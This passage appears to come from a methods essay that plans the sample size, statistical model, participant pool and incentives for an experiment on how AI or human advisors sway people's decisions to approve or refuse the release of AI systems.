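n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 326

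The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a 5-point difference, 30% versus 35%, the requirement rises to about 1,374 decisions.

Six decisions by one person contain less information than six decisions by different people, because someone who has approved one unsafe system is more likely to approve another. If the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ and each person makes m of them, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

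design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six unsafe cases per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so each group needs about 652 decisions, or 109 people. Doubling the cases to 12 reduces this only to 87, and adding more cases cannot reduce it below about 65.

Comparing three groups in pairs takes three tests, and each one could produce a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by three, which raises the required sample to 145 people per group.

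That would be enough if the experimenter cared only about these particular cases. But the aim is to learn about release decisions in general, and the 60 pairs are only a sample of the cases that reviewers might meet. An advisor may help a great deal with one case and do harm with another. If the effect of switching advisors has a standard deviation of τ across cases, and the experiment has K unsafe cases with n people in each group, then approximately

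(standard error)² = τ² / K + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (design effect) / (n × m)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. The first stays the same however many people take part. Suppose τ is 12 percentage points, so that an average benefit of 10 points ranges from about −2 to 22 in two thirds of cases. The following table shows how many people each group then needs to detect the 10-point difference, including the correction for three comparisons.

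| Different unsafe cases | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 20 | 589 |
| 40 | 233 |
| 60 | 194 |
| 120 | 166 |

With 60 unsafe cases, the experimenter could round up to 200 people per group, or 600 altogether. Each unsafe case would then get about 20 decisions in each group. The value of τ is a guess that a pilot should check, because a larger τ would require more cases.

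This sample is large enough for the main comparison but too small for some other analyses. Each participant with an advisor gets wrong advice on only two unsafe systems. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in those cases would take about 231 people per group, even without allowing for variation across cases or multiple comparisons. Testing whether hard detection widens that difference by 10 points would take more than 600. The plan should therefore describe these analyses as exploratory.

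A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of variation into account when analysing the results. It treats the participants and the cases as samples from larger populations:

log-odds of approval = average + effect of advisor + person's leaning + case's difficulty + case's own response to the advisor

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Terms can be added on this scale without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. Hossain and colleagues used such a model for their 960 decisions. It included participants' leanings and scenarios' difficulty, but the description includes no term that lets an interface's effect vary between scenarios. Their interval for the benefit of the consequence view already included zero, and without that term it may be too narrow for new scenarios.

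### Experts, payment and realism

Six hundred professional reviewers of AI systems would be very hard to find, so the main experiment has to use online participants. Their responses can show how the source of advice affects educated people who read a file carefully, but specialists might notice errors that these participants miss, or trust their own judgment more. Self-described expertise is no substitute for professional experience, because in the abstention experiment people's responses to the AI depended on how expert they thought they were, not on their actual accuracy.

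A second experiment could test the most important comparison on professionals. A crossover, in which each reviewer works with both advisors, would detect a 10-point difference on a fixed set of cases with about 44 reviewers, provided that carry-over is small. Each reviewer would need a different set of files for each advisor, and preferably a break of a few weeks between the two. If the reviewers responded much like the online participants, the larger online experiment would be a more credible guide to professionals' decisions.

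Payment gives participants a reason to avoid errors, but advice still influences them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants withheld judgment 35% of the time without advice and 1% with it. When money was at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. Payment also made participants more accurate and more willing to override the AI. A release reviewer can usually withhold judgment by asking for more tests, so an experiment that offers only approval or refusal misses this effect of advice. Adding a request for more tests as a third option would reveal the effect, but the experimenter would have to decide in advance how to score that choice.

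The penalties should also give participants a reason to judge the files instead of refusing every system. If the penalty for an unsafe approval were ten times that for a needless refusal, participants who approved 30% of the unsafe systems and refused 13% of the safe ones would lose about 19 units over the 12 cases. They would lose only 6 by refusing everything, so sensible participants would soon stop reading the files. With a ratio of two to one, the same errors would lose them about 4.4 units, which is better than refusing everything. The experimenter could still calculate the losses from the observed errors at ten to one, but participants who faced that ratio would probably refuse more often.

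Twelve files at five minutes each take an hour, but a real release review takes much longer and involves several people who can question each other. Real reviewers also know that a refusal may delay a product their colleagues have worked on for months, and a bonus of a few cents can't reproduce that pressure. An experimenter could recreate part of it by telling a random half of the participants that a manager is waiting for approval, then check whether they give more weight to an advisor who recommends approval than the other half does.
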